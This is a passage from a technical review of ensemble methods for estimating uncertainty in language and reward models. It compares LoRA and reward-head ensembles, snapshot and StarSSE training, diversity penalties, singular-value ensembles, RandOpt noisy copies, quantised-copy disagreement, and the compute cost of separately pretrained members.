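More recent work on reward models seems to find plenty of disagreement without separate pretraining. In Figure 1 of *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025), ten reward models give widely different scores to one answer about who created Superman. The paper describes the ten as independently trained, but they all use the same Gemma-2B network, which the researchers first trained as a single reward model and then froze. Only the final layer, or head, is separate for each model. Its 2,048 weights turn the network's internal features into a score.

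*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, by Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, reports how much the ten scores vary on a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses. The scores run from 1 to 20.

| Type of question | Variance of the preferred response's score | Variance of the difference between the two responses' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Hard chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
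| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

A variance of 4 means a standard deviation of 2 points, which is substantial on this scale. But only the difference between two scores determines which response wins. If the heads' scores for the two responses varied independently and by similar amounts, the variance of the difference would be about twice the variance in the middle column. The actual variance was far smaller, which implies that the two scores have a correlation of about 0.72 in chat and 0.99 in reasoning. Much of the disagreement, and almost all of it on reasoning questions, comes from heads scoring both responses higher or lower together.

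Some of the variance may also be left over from the heads' starting weights. With the network frozen, the training loss is convex in each head's weights, so longer training on the same comparisons would tend to bring the heads' predictions together. Training lasted only 2,060 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001. The optimiser typically changes a weight by no more than about the learning rate at each step, so the total change is at most about 0.02. Common software starts the weights of a layer this size in a range of about ±0.02. If the heads started this way, training could not have removed much of their initial randomness. Young's theorem describes a similar effect in networks whose disagreement equals noise from their initial weights.

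A short calculation shows what such disagreement measures. Head i gives a response the score $w_i \cdot h$, where $w_i$ contains the head's weights and h the network's features for that response. If the heads differ by independent random amounts with variance τ² in each weight, the variance of their scores is

$$\tau^2 \lVert h \rVert^2$$

The score is then most uncertain where the features have the largest overall size. A developer could calculate that size from one network, without an ensemble. It might still be related to error, but it cannot show that the network has represented a response wrongly, because every head uses the same features.

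### Does the variance between heads track errors?

Banerjee and colleagues tested the variance indirectly by using it in reinforcement learning. They trained 80 copies of the language model GPT-2 with a standard method and 80 with a method that strengthened the penalty wherever the heads disagreed. A separate, larger reward model scored 29% of the standard copies below the original model, compared with 5% of the copies trained with the variance.

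The comparison does not isolate the value of knowing which responses the heads disagree on. The new method multiplied the penalty by the variance, which averaged more than 4, so it also restrained the language model more strongly overall. A constant penalty of the same average strength would be a fairer baseline. Randomly reassigning the variances to different responses would be an even more direct test. If performance stayed the same, it would not matter which responses the heads disagreed on.

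A later experiment in *Risk-Aware Alignment* separates these effects better. It used 20 heads on a Llama network with about 1 billion parameters, and this time trained the whole network. For each of 512 prompts, the researchers generated 16 responses and calculated exactly how a small update would change the probability of choosing each one. They then checked whether the update raised the average score under another reward model, trained on human preferences, which they treated as the ground truth.

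When the 16 responses started with equal probabilities, an update based on the average scores made matters worse 29.2% of the time. Subtracting a weighted average for the prompt from each response's score, then dividing by that score's variance, reduced this to 23.5%. In this setting, the size of an update does not affect whether it helps or harms, so the improvement cannot come from making all the updates smaller. The variances must have carried some useful information about which scores to trust.

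How the variance was used also mattered. Subtracting a tenth of it from the score, which resembles a method Eisenstein and colleagues tried, raised the failure rate to 31.0%. In full reinforcement learning, the division method reduced failures for most of the penalty settings. With the weakest penalty, the failure rate fell from 37.8% to 24.7% for a 1.4-billion-parameter language model and from 64.3% to 4.7% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

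These are the best results for disagreement within a single network, but they measure the quality of updates instead of how well variance ranks errors. The method might work because responses with large features have less reliable scores, in which case it would not need several members. The experiments also do not include separately pretrained networks, so they do not show how many errors the heads share.

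### Better calibration is not the same as finding errors

Question-answering studies usually compare an ensemble with one of its own members. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *Ensemble of Low-Rank Adapters for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning*, built LoRA ensembles from LLaMA-13b, a language model with 13 billion parameters. Each ensemble had five rank-8 members, and each member had about 6 million trainable parameters. They tested the ensembles on six sets of multiple-choice questions covering common sense, school science and academic subjects.

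The unadapted model, with three worked examples in its prompt, was often wrong but fairly well calibrated. A single LoRA member was more accurate after fine-tuning but overconfident in its wrong answers. Averaging five members usually improved both accuracy and calibration considerably over a single member. LoRA ensembles also beat two alternatives that need less compute: fine-tuning only the final layer several times, and Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one model repeatedly while switching off random parts of it.

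Wang and colleagues also tried methods that keep members closer to the pretrained model or limit their training. These methods usually improved calibration, with mixed effects on accuracy, and ensembling typically brought further gains. This is encouraging for fine-tuned ensembles, since their members were already similar. But every ensemble in the comparison started from the same checkpoint, so the results do not show how much sharing it reduced the gains. Balabanov and Linander's LoRA ensemble has the same limitation.

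An ensemble can also become better calibrated without becoming better at detecting errors. To measure calibration error, Wang and colleagues grouped answers by confidence and compared the average confidence in each group with the share of correct answers. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 95% confidence each and gets 75 right. Its calibration error is 20 percentage points. If ensembling lowers the confidence on every question to 80% without changing any answers, the calibration error falls to 5 points. But every answer still has the same confidence, so confidence doesn't help the user tell the 25 wrong answers from the 75 right ones.

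A common measure of detection is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counted as half. In this example AUROC is 0.5 before and after ensembling, which is no better than guessing. Wang and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well questions from another subject area are recognised, and they score uncertainty by the confidence of the averaged prediction, not by disagreement. A model can answer an unfamiliar question correctly or a familiar one incorrectly, so success at recognising unfamiliar questions would not show that the ensemble finds its own errors.

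To test whether disagreement adds information about errors, we have to compare questions on which the averaged prediction is equally confident. Suppose all five members give an answer a probability of 0.7 on one question, while on another, three members give 0.9 and two give 0.4, which also averages 0.7. If the averages are calibrated for both kinds of question, 30% of the answers are wrong in each case, and the disagreement adds no information. It helps only if the error rate on questions of the second kind is higher or lower than 30%.

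Good overall calibration does not show whether an ensemble's disagreement predicts its errors. Gleave and Irving's averaged predictions were well calibrated across all comparisons, but they could still have been overconfident on comparisons where the models disagreed and underconfident on the rest. Disagreement can also be useful without improving error detection, for instance by separating questions that more data would help answer from those whose answers depend on chance.

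### What an ensemble adds to repeated sampling

For free-text answers, the right baseline for an ensemble is a single model that gives the same number of answers to the same question. If the single model's answers differ in meaning, that already warns the user of a possible error, so the ensemble should get credit only for the additional warnings it gives.

In the earlier example, the pretrained model is 95.3% sure that Sydney is Australia's capital, and a user who asks it ten times has a 38.5% chance of seeing "Canberra" at least once. Asking each of the five fine-tuned members twice raises that chance to only 38.8%, so nearly all the warning comes from uncertainty that was already present in the pretrained model.

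If one of the five members instead assigned Canberra a probability of 95.3%, asking each member twice would reveal the conflict more than 99% of the time. An evaluation that compares an ensemble only with a single answer cannot distinguish the two cases, because ten answers give more warning than one in both.

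## Can members built from one checkpoint be made to disagree usefully?

A developer with only one checkpoint can still make the members differ, either by changing how they train or by adding noise to their weights. Differences are easy to create, since scrambling one member's weights would make it disagree with the others on almost everything, but only some are useful. The pooled loss equals the members' average loss minus the spread, so extra difference improves the pooled prediction only if it raises the spread by more than it raises the average loss. To help find errors, disagreement must rise more on wrong answers than on right ones. Some methods improve the pooled prediction with image classifiers, but there is much less evidence on whether they help find errors, especially for language models.

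### Exploring around one fine-tuned model

Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023), in *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, tested how much ensembles can gain from better exploration. They used five ResNet-50 image classifiers pretrained separately on ImageNet with supervision, and five more pretrained separately without labels. The target tasks were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain 10 and 100 kinds of everyday object, and SUN-397, which contains 397 kinds of scene. The finetune and pretrain ensembles they compared each had five members.

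They then tried to improve on the finetune ensemble with Snapshot Ensembles, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2017. The first member is an ordinary fine-tuned model. The developer then raises the learning rate, so that the weights move away from their current solution, and lowers it along a cosine curve until they settle again. The settled weights become the second member and the starting point for the next cycle. Four cycles produce five members along a path that leads away from the checkpoint.

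Starting each cycle from the previous member is a weakness, because each new member had lower test accuracy than the one before. Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose a variant, StarSSE, that starts every later cycle from the first fine-tuned model instead. The later members surround the first like the points of a star, each one cycle away from it. Because the first model has already reached a good region, the later cycles can explore with a higher learning rate than is best for ordinary fine-tuning.

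| Pretraining and task | Finetune ensemble | Snapshot Ensemble | StarSSE | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels, SUN-397 | 62.23% | 63.63% | 64.20% | 64.65% |
| With labels, CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.04% | 86.30% | 86.82% |
| With labels, CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.30% | 97.39% | 97.69% |
| Without labels, SUN-397 | 65.77% | 65.79% | 66.37% | 67.04% |
| Without labels, CIFAR-100 | 87.33% | 87.11% | 87.63% | 88.10% |
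| Without labels, CIFAR-10 | 97.97% | 97.94% | 98.06% | 98.14% |

StarSSE closed 81% of the gap between the finetune and pretrain ensembles on SUN-397 after supervised pretraining, and 39% to 56% of it in four other cases. In the remaining case, CIFAR-10 after supervised pretraining, it did worse than plain fine-tuning. The pretrain ensemble's lead there was only 0.17 points, so there was little to gain from diversity, and slightly weaker members may have cancelled that gain. The results for Snapshot Ensembles and StarSSE are averages of only two runs each.

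On CIFAR-100, the later StarSSE members were individually slightly less accurate than an ordinary fine-tuned model, yet the ensemble was more accurate. Their errors must therefore have overlapped less, so members from one checkpoint can be made to differ usefully. Varying the learning rate and other settings between members, as Mustafa and colleagues did, also helped StarSSE but did not close its gap to the pretrain ensemble.

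The best settings for both methods kept all the members in one loss basin. With long cycles and a high learning rate, Snapshot Ensembles left the basin, and accuracy dipped along the line between the weights of the first and fifth members. Later members fitted the training data as well as earlier ones but did worse and worse on test images, so they were losing the benefit of pretraining. Adding more of them eventually lowered the ensemble's accuracy. The damage comes from reaching another basin by training on a small dataset alone. Separate basins are not harmful in themselves, since the members of a pretrain ensemble presumably occupy different ones and perform best.

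StarSSE's advantage also depended on test images resembling the training images. Sadrtdinov and colleagues tested the CIFAR-100 ensembles on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise and compression, and both cyclical methods were less robust than the plain finetune ensemble. Averaging the weights of the StarSSE members gave better results on these images than either ensemble, but it produces a single model, so there are no members to disagree. With CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, both methods beat the plain finetune ensemble on ordinary images. The researchers didn't compare them with a pretrain ensemble, because pretraining CLIP several times would have taken too much compute.

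### Rewarding members for being different

A developer can add a term to the training loss that rewards members for differing, instead of hoping that exploration produces useful differences. Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this for reward models in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. They had found that plain LoRA ensembles estimated uncertainty poorly, and they suspected that a lack of diversity was the cause.

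In LoRA's product BA, A picks out features of the layer's input and B turns them into changes in the output. Zhai and colleagues stack the A matrices of all the members on top of one another. If the members are identical, the stack has no higher rank than a single A. Rank is hard to optimise directly, so they use the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the stack's singular values. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it stretches its input along a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing by the Frobenius norm stops the training from raising the score simply by making the weights larger:

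$$\text{diversity} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}}$$

In an ensemble of five rank-1 members, each A is a single row. If all five rows are the same, the stack has one nonzero singular value and the diversity is 1. If the rows are perpendicular and equally long, the stack has five equal singular values and the diversity is √5, or about 2.24.

This term measures differences between weights, which do not guarantee different predictions. LoRA initializes each A matrix randomly, and random rows in a wide layer are already nearly perpendicular. For five members of rank 8 in a layer with 4,096 inputs, the diversity is about 99.9% of its maximum before training begins. Yet the LoRA updates don't change any member's output at that point, because every B starts at zero. The term can keep the A matrices from becoming alike during training, but it can hardly make them more different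 than they were initially.

The rest of the loss lets members differ in another way. It compares the members' average reward for the preferred answer with their average reward for the rejected one, so the loss does not penalize one member for scoring an answer too high if another scores it too low by the same amount. Such disagreement does not necessarily mean that the average is unreliable.

Zhai and colleagues applied the method to Reddit summaries and to an assistant's replies, and used the standard deviation of the members' rewards as a penalty in reinforcement learning. They report that the diverse ensembles measure uncertainty well and that the penalty reduces over-optimisation, where a language model's scores keep rising while its answers get worse. They judged the reward models' uncertainty by calibration error, which can improve even if the uncertainty is no better at separating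 right answers from wrong ones.

### A penalty that acts on predictions

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded differences between predictions directly. They returned to their byte-level models and split a parent and a branch after 125 of 200 bytes of text per parameter. The parent trained normally, while the branch minimised

$$L_{\text{branch}} - 2\lambda \cdot \text{spread}$$

where λ sets the strength of the reward for differing from the parent. At λ = 1, the branch is in effect trained to minimise the loss of the pooled prediction, so it should learn to correct the parent where it can. The table shows the results on new text for the model with 2.8 million parameters, in bits per byte.

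| Pair | Average member loss | Spread | Pooled loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary branch (λ = 0) | 1.5421 | 0.0075 | 1.5346 |
| λ = 0.25 | 1.5432 | 0.0089 | 1.5342 |
| λ = 0.5 | 1.5447 | 0.0110 | 1.5337 |
| λ = 1 | 1.5544 | 0.0204 | 1.5340 |
| Independent runs | 1.5421 | 0.0303 | 1.5118 |

The strongest penalty nearly tripled the spread, but the members' average loss rose by almost as much as the spread did. At best, the penalty lowered the pooled loss by 0.0009, compared with 0.0228 for independent training. In four models with up to 51 million parameters, λ = 1 multiplied the spread by 2.30 to 2.72, but higher member loss cancelled 93% to 106% of the increase in spread. With arithmetic pooling, the pooled loss got worse at every size.

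The result also shows that the visible share of the error can mislead. With an unavoidable loss of 0.593 bits per byte, the penalty raised the share of reducible loss that appears as spread from 0.8% to 2.1%. But the invisible part hardly changed, falling from 0.942 to 0.941, so the penalty had created almost all of the newly visible error.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the penalty is pointless, which is fair for prediction. A penalised branch could still help detect errors if it disagreed with the parent mainly where the parent was wrong. The averages cannot rule this out, though such a branch should also have improved the pooled prediction. The experiment used one parent and one branch at each size and penalised only the branch, so training all members jointly might give a somewhat different result.

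### Rescaling what pretraining learned

A more restrictive approach keeps the directions that pretraining found and changes only their strength. Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, write each pretrained weight matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each term detects one pattern $v_i$ in the layer's input and adds a pattern $u_i$ to the output, scaled by a strength $\sigma_i$. The members share the patterns, but each trains its own strengths, biases and final layer. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, each member therefore trains only 4,096 strengths, compared with 65,536 parameters for LoRA at rank 8.

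On film reviews, with eight members in each ensemble, the singular-value ensemble had a calibration error of 2.8 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for LoRA and 4.7 for full fine-tuning. It was slightly less accurate than either, at 92.0%. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, a singular-value ensemble built from Llama-2-7B had an accuracy of 85.8% and a calibration error of 3.8 points. A LoRA ensemble had an accuracy of 86.0% and a calibration error of 9.0 points, but it had only five members, while the singular-value ensemble had sixteen.

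Turkoglu and colleagues also measured disagreement, using the same formula as BALD. They fine-tuned vision transformers on CIFAR-100 and then tested them on CIFAR-10, which has different classes. The singular-value members disagreed much less overall than fully fine-tuned members, but their disagreement rose by a factor of 3.4 on the unfamiliar images, compared with 3.2 for the fully fine-tuned members. Discarding each ensemble's least certain predictions removed errors at essentially the same rate. Low disagreement can therefore be as informative as high disagreement, provided it rises on images that are unfamiliar or likely to be misclassified.

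This supports using restricted members as a substitute for full fine-tuning that needs fewer resources, but both ensembles start from shared pretrained weights. Turkoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can inherit biases and misleading cues from the pretrained network, since it only rescales existing directions. The method also depends on good pretraining. Among the ensembles they compared on CIFAR-100, it ranked last with random weights and first with their strongest pretrained network.

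### Noise before fine-tuning

The singular-value ensemble also tests noise added *before* fine-tuning. Each member's strengths start with random changes of about 1%. Because all members train on the same batches, they would stay identical if they started out identical, final layers included. The noise prevents this, and training then moves the members towards different strengths.

The first-order argument about shared mistakes indicates where such noise would survive. Suppose each member starts with independent noise of standard deviation τ on every weight, and all of them train until they fit the same examples exactly. If the network behaves linearly, training removes the part of the noise that affects those examples and leaves the rest. The variance of the members' outputs on a new input x is then

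$$\tau^2 \lVert g_{\perp}(x) \rVert^2$$

where $g_{\perp}(x)$ is the part of the output's gradient that is perpendicular to the gradients of all the training examples. The variance is zero for questions that the fine-tuning data settle and larger for questions they say little about. This is useful behaviour, and ordinary fine-tuning from identical weights would not produce it under the same assumptions, because those members would all end up with the same predictions.

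The noise does not help with errors that all members inherit. The pretrained model in the earlier example has log-odds of 3 for Sydney as the capital of Australia. If fine-tuning never covers the subject, the noise has to shift the log-odds with a standard deviation of 3 for just 16% of the members to answer "Canberra". Noise of that size would also flip 16% of the members on every true belief that the model holds with equal confidence, unless false beliefs are more sensitive to the weights. The developer also sets the overall level of disagreement by choosing τ. Young's objection that disagreement can be leftover noise from the starting weights applies here because the developer adds that noise deliberately.

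Qin and colleagues also added noise to pretrained language models before fine-tuning them, but they measured whether the fine-tuned models stayed linearly connected, and found that they did. A direct test of error detection would be to fine-tune an ensemble of noisy copies and an ensemble of noise-free copies on the same data in the same order, then compare how well disagreement within each ensemble identifies wrong answers among those given with equal confidence.

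### Random copies that vote

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, skip fine-tuning altogether. Their method, RandOpt, builds an ensemble in four steps:

1. Make N copies of the pretrained model and add different Gaussian noise to the weights of each.
2. Score every copy on a small set of questions with known answers.
3. Keep the K copies with the highest scores.
4. On a new question, let each of these copies answer, and return the most common answer.

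N is typically in the thousands and K is 50. The search is random, in a space with billions of dimensions, and it fails on a network without pretraining. But in tests on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of noisy copies that beat the original model on a task rose steadily with model size. Gan and Isola describe the parameter space around a large pretrained model as a thicket of task-specific solutions.

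With equal training compute, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard methods on mathematics, coding, writing and chemistry. The comparison favours RandOpt in one respect, because it combined 50 answers to each question while some competing models gave only one. Voting over repeated answers helps those models too, and raised the score of an evolution-strategy version of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 42.6% to 61.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

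Part of RandOpt's gain comes from formatting. Gan and Isola broke down the results of a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, where the checker accepts an answer only if it follows a particular marker. The ensemble scored 86.7%. That total includes 19.0% of questions on which the original model had produced the right number in the wrong format, and another 12.3% on which it had produced a wrong number. Formatting therefore accounts for about three-fifths of the newly correct answers. Some of the other corrections may come from voting rather than from any new ability in the copies.

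The size of the noise can vary across the network. Yoshihara and Hamade (2026) point out in *Modular Norm RandOpt* that a transformer's parts differ in function and sensitivity, so equal noise may barely affect one part while badly disrupting another. Their September variant measures the noise in each weight matrix by how much it can stretch an input, then scales it to a target for that part of the network, with some adjustment for sensitivity. Scoring and voting stay the same.

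On GSM8K, 25 candidates chosen this way beat 300 from the original method, and 100 did on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The variant had a higher average score in 14 of 21 combinations of task and model size and tied in one. It did worse on completing stories, and on coding with the smaller models.

The best of 3,000 copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model got 16.2% of Countdown problems right, but a vote among 25 copies from a search of about the same size got 39.1%. On GSM8K, the figures were 64.4% and 74.4%. Such gains are possible only if the copies make different mistakes. If the wrong answers differ from one another, the correct answer can win with a small minority of the votes. Yoshihara and Hamade found that better individual candidates explained little of their improvement on GSM8K. Most of it was associated with how votes for the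 correct answer were distributed across questions, since an extra correct vote can change the result only where the vote is close.

### Specialists can share a false belief

RandOpt's copies seem to contradict the view that models close to one checkpoint are nearly the same. Gan and Isola ranked 500 noisy copies on seven tasks and calculated the correlation between the rankings for each pair of tasks. Their measure of specialisation, called spectral discordance, is

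$$D = 1 - \text{average correlation between tasks}$$

The measure D is 0 if the same copies do best at everything, and 1 if a copy's rank in mathematics is unrelated to its rank in chemistry. D rose with the size of the Qwen2.5 model, and Gan and Isola conclude that the copies are specialists.

A value of D near 1 means that the rankings are unrelated. If gains on one task caused losses on another, the correlations would be negative and D could rise above 1, to at most 7/6 with seven tasks. Random error in measuring each copy's accuracy also weakens the correlations, so some of the apparent specialisation may be noise.

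More importantly, D is based on accuracy across whole tasks, so it can't be used to tell whether the copies give the same wrong answer to a particular question. Suppose small noise shifts the log-odds for Sydney with a standard deviation of 1. Each copy then has about a 0.13% chance of changing its answer to "Canberra", and 25 copies all answer "Sydney" 97% of the time. Their Countdown scores could still vary widely, because a small change at any of many points in a long calculation can alter the result. Choosing the copies with the best Countdown scores would not correct the "Sydney" answer.

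A small experiment in the same paper suggests that diversity near a checkpoint depends on the diversity of the pretraining data. Gan and Isola pretrained a simple network to continue curves, then gave it the start of a straight line. Noisy copies of the network continued the line in many different ways if pretraining had included many types of curve, but in nearly the same way if it had included only straight lines. By analogy, if a language model was pretrained on text that consistently repeated a false claim, few nearby copies may contradict that claim, though the experiment did not test facts.

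A more accurate vote does not necessarily make errors easier to detect. Suppose a vote of 25 copies is right on 74% of questions. At that accuracy, the votes on the other 26% could be close, which would alert the user to a possible error, or unanimous, which would not.

### Do rounded copies reveal errors?

*One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, November 2026) tested error detection directly with another kind of perturbed copy, made by quantisation. Quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory, and this rounding changes some of the model's answers. In the study, an 8-bit copy of a model answers each question, and a copy with fewer bits reads the same question and assigns a probability to that answer. A low probability might be a sign that the answer is wrong.

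Khan and T tried this on 8,398 multiple-choice questions with two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. They chose the best copy and disagreement score on half the questions and tested them on the other half. The table gives the AUROC for finding wrong answers, where 0.5 is chance.

| Warning sign | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Doubt of the lower-precision copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
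| Several measures of confidence and disagreement combined | 0.691 | 0.770 |
| Doubt of the 8-bit copy after reordering the options | 0.732 | 0.809 |

Disagreement with the second copy added almost no information beyond the first copy's own uncertainty. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 in the smaller model. Combining them gave a small gain, which disappeared when Khan and T shuffled the disagreement scores among questions of similar difficulty, so the gain came from real differences between questions.

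They also replaced rounding with Gaussian noise of the same average size, which connects the result to RandOpt. Over three draws, the noisy copies had an average AUROC of 0.597 (range 0.531 to 0.649), compared with 0.550 for 4-bit rounding. Rounding therefore does not seem to reveal anything that random noise would not.

Among 14 rounded and noisy copies, the more answers a copy changed, the less useful its disagreement was for detecting the original's errors, with a rank correlation of −0.90. A 3-bit copy changed 74% of the answers and was right about as often as random guessing. By one standard measure of the difference between predictions, its disagreement tended to be higher where the original was right than where it was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.410. A copy that answers almost at random differs most from the original where the original is most confident, and those answers are more often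 right.

Reordering the options worked better than consulting the lower-precision copy and took only about a third more compute. On the third of questions where the smaller model was most confident, it still got 29.5% wrong. Reordering detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.673 for entropy and 0.658 for the lower-precision copy. Part of this advantage may come from exposing letter preferences like those Ali found. Reordering would be less effective at exposing a wrong answer that the model chooses wherever it appears, and the method can't be applied directly to free text.

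The two models in this study are small and had no task-specific fine-tuning. RandOpt worked poorly on Countdown below about 1.5 billion parameters, so noisy copies of larger models may be more informative. RandOpt also discards the copies most damaged by noise, whose disagreement was least useful here. To find out whether this selection helps, one could compare the chosen copies' vote counts with the original model's confidence on the same questions.

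## Is it worth pretraining the members separately?

Ensemble members fine-tuned from one checkpoint keep most of that checkpoint's errors, even if each is fine-tuned differently. Gleave and Irving suggested that pretraining several distinct, smaller models may be better for estimating uncertainty. The main objection is that five members need five pretraining runs.

A developer can reuse separately pretrained models many times. Eisenstein and colleagues fine-tuned 225 reward models from their 15 pretrained T5 models. But the same compute could have been used to pretrain larger models, so the case for an ensemble depends on how it compares with one larger model as well as with an ensemble that takes less compute.

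### The price of partly shared training

Members can share the first part of one training run and then continue separately. If M members share a fraction s of their training, the total compute, counted in complete runs, is

$$s + M(1 - s)$$

The table combines this compute requirement with the branching law, which gives the share of disagreement that remains after shared training. It also includes smaller ensembles of fully independent members for comparison. An ensemble of M members has roughly 1 − 1/M times the spread of a very large one.

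| Ensemble | Compute (complete runs) | Spread, relative to five independent members |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent members | 5 | 100% |
| Five members sharing the first 10% of training | 4.6 | 69% |
| Five members sharing the first 50% | 3 | 37% |
| Five members sharing the first 90% | 1.4 | 18% |
| Three independent members | 3 | 83% |
| Two independent members | 2 | 63% |

These figures are calculated from a law fitted to pairs of small models, not measured on five-member ensembles. The 90% row is beyond the range that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested and probably overstates the spread.

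If the law holds, partial sharing is a poor choice for anyone with enough compute for two full runs. Three independent members take as much compute to train as five that share half their training, but they have more than twice the spread and take less compute to use. Sharing only the first tenth of training saves 8% of the compute but loses 31% of the spread.

Branching may still help a developer decide whether independent runs are worth the compute. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues suggest estimating the spread of an independent pair by measuring the spread of a branched pair and dividing it by the fraction the law predicts is kept. A pair that shares 62.5% of its training takes the compute of 1.375 runs instead of 2. The law predicts that such a pair keeps 30% of the spread, but the measured fractions varied around that value. The resulting estimates would have been between about a fifth too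 low and a quarter too high, even for the models used to fit the law.

### When does an ensemble beat one larger model?

Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text. An ensemble of M members with N parameters each therefore takes about as much compute to train as one model with MN parameters on the same text. The two also use about the same compute to answer a question.

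Since the spread is the amount by which pooling lowers the members' average loss, the ensemble beats the larger model if

$$\text{spread} > \bar{L} - L_{\text{large}}$$

where $\bar{L}$ is the members' average loss and $L_{\text{large}}$ is the larger model's loss. In words, the spread must exceed what the larger model gains over an average member.

Both sides shrink as models grow. Suppose the part of a model's loss that depends on its size is $aN^{-\alpha}$, and a very large ensemble has a spread of $cN^{-\gamma}$. Making one model M times larger lowers its loss by $a(1 - M^{-\alpha})N^{-\alpha}$, while pooling M members lowers the loss by $c(1 - 1/M)N^{-\gamma}$. If α is greater than γ, the gain from size shrinks faster, and the ensemble wins once each member has more parameters than

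$$N^{*} = \left[\frac{a\,(1 - M^{-\alpha})}{c\,(1 - 1/M)}\right]^{1/(\alpha - \gamma)}$$

That condition, α greater than γ, holds in every model family that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted. They also derive a higher threshold for a stronger alternative, which divides the extra compute between more parameters and more text.

The fitted laws' numerical predictions are very uncertain. For Pythia models trained on a fixed amount of text, a pair should overtake one larger model at between 2.9 trillion and 1,600 trillion parameters per member. For DataDecide models compared at equal training compute, the range is 20 billion to 750 billion. A third member would become worthwhile only at much larger sizes, starting at 1.3 trillion parameters per member for DataDecide. These ranges account only for uncertainty about the unavoidable loss, not for other errors in the fitted laws. The formula for the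 threshold also magnifies small errors because it raises a ratio to the power 1/(α − γ). If the two exponents differ by 0.1, a 10% error in the ratio changes the threshold by a factor of 2.6.

At the sizes tested so far, most ensembles had a higher loss than a single larger model. Three byte-level models with 6.5 million parameters each had a pooled loss of 0.918 nats per byte, compared with 0.859 for a single model with 21 million parameters trained on the same text. Three members with 51 million parameters each had a pooled loss of about 0.795, compared with 0.764 for a single model with 170 million. In both comparisons, the single model had slightly more parameters than the three members combined. The gap in loss roughly halved as size increased.

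Whether a separately pretrained ensemble comes out ahead can depend on which single model it is compared with. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested a pair of DataDecide models, each with 371 million parameters and trained on about 29 billion tokens. The pair's pooled loss was 0.5594 nats per byte. A single model with 759 million parameters, trained on the same amount of text, did worse, at 0.5650. Another with 598 million parameters, trained on about 37 billion tokens, matched the pair's loss using almost exactly as much training compute. The models were at different stages of their learning-rate schedules, so training each one for this compute budget might give a different result.

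A rough calculation can estimate how much spread an ensemble needs to match a single larger model trained with the same total compute. Suppose the reducible loss falls as the 0.25 power of model size when the amount of text grows in proportion. Doubling the training compute then lowers the reducible loss by about 8%. A pair has half the spread of a very large ensemble, so it can match this gain only if the very large ensemble's spread is at least about 17% of the reducible loss. For five members, the requirement rises to about 23%. Among the public models pretrained with different seeds, the spread was an estimated 5% to 15% of the reducible loss, even with the highest plausible value for the unavoidable loss.

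Ensembles did better on specialised text, such as chess games, folk tunes in letter notation, chemical structures and formal proofs. Their spread on such text could be several times higher than on web text, and many ensembles beat single models with the same budget.

### When text is scarce

Larger models gain less when there is no new text to train them on. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) studied this situation by training models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens of web text. With ordinary settings, making the models larger eventually increased their loss. Stronger weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, solved the problem. The best weight decay for the largest models was about 30 times the usual value.

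With this change, loss fell steadily with size towards an estimated limit of 3.43. A single model with 300 million parameters had a loss of 3.57, so increasing its size could lower the loss by at most 0.14. Pooling more models of that size brought the loss towards 3.34, a reduction of 0.23. By the 1 − 1/M rule, three members should lower the loss by about 0.15, and they did beat the limit for a single model. Members with 150 million parameters were too small to beat it, since even the estimated limit for pooling them was above 3.43.

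A large ensemble did better when its members made more passes through the text, with less weight decay, than was best for a single model, although each member then overfitted more. These settings lowered the ensemble's estimated limit from 3.34 to 3.27. The benefit of the additional differences between members outweighed the damage to each one, which was not the case with the diversity penalty that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried.

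Most language models train under very different conditions from those Kim and colleagues studied. Their 300-million-parameter models had less than one distinct token per parameter, while a common compute-efficient recipe uses about 20. They expect their setting to become more relevant because pretraining compute grows about fourfold each year, while web text grows by only 3%. Their results were similar with up to 1.6 billion tokens, but they estimated the limits by extrapolating from four model sizes and at most five ensemble members.

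Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) argued in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that a larger single model can match an ensemble. Their evidence includes image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' result, because extra parameters help most when there is enough data to use them. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues predict that ensembles will eventually do better even without heavy reuse of text, but so far the larger model has done better in most of their comparisons.

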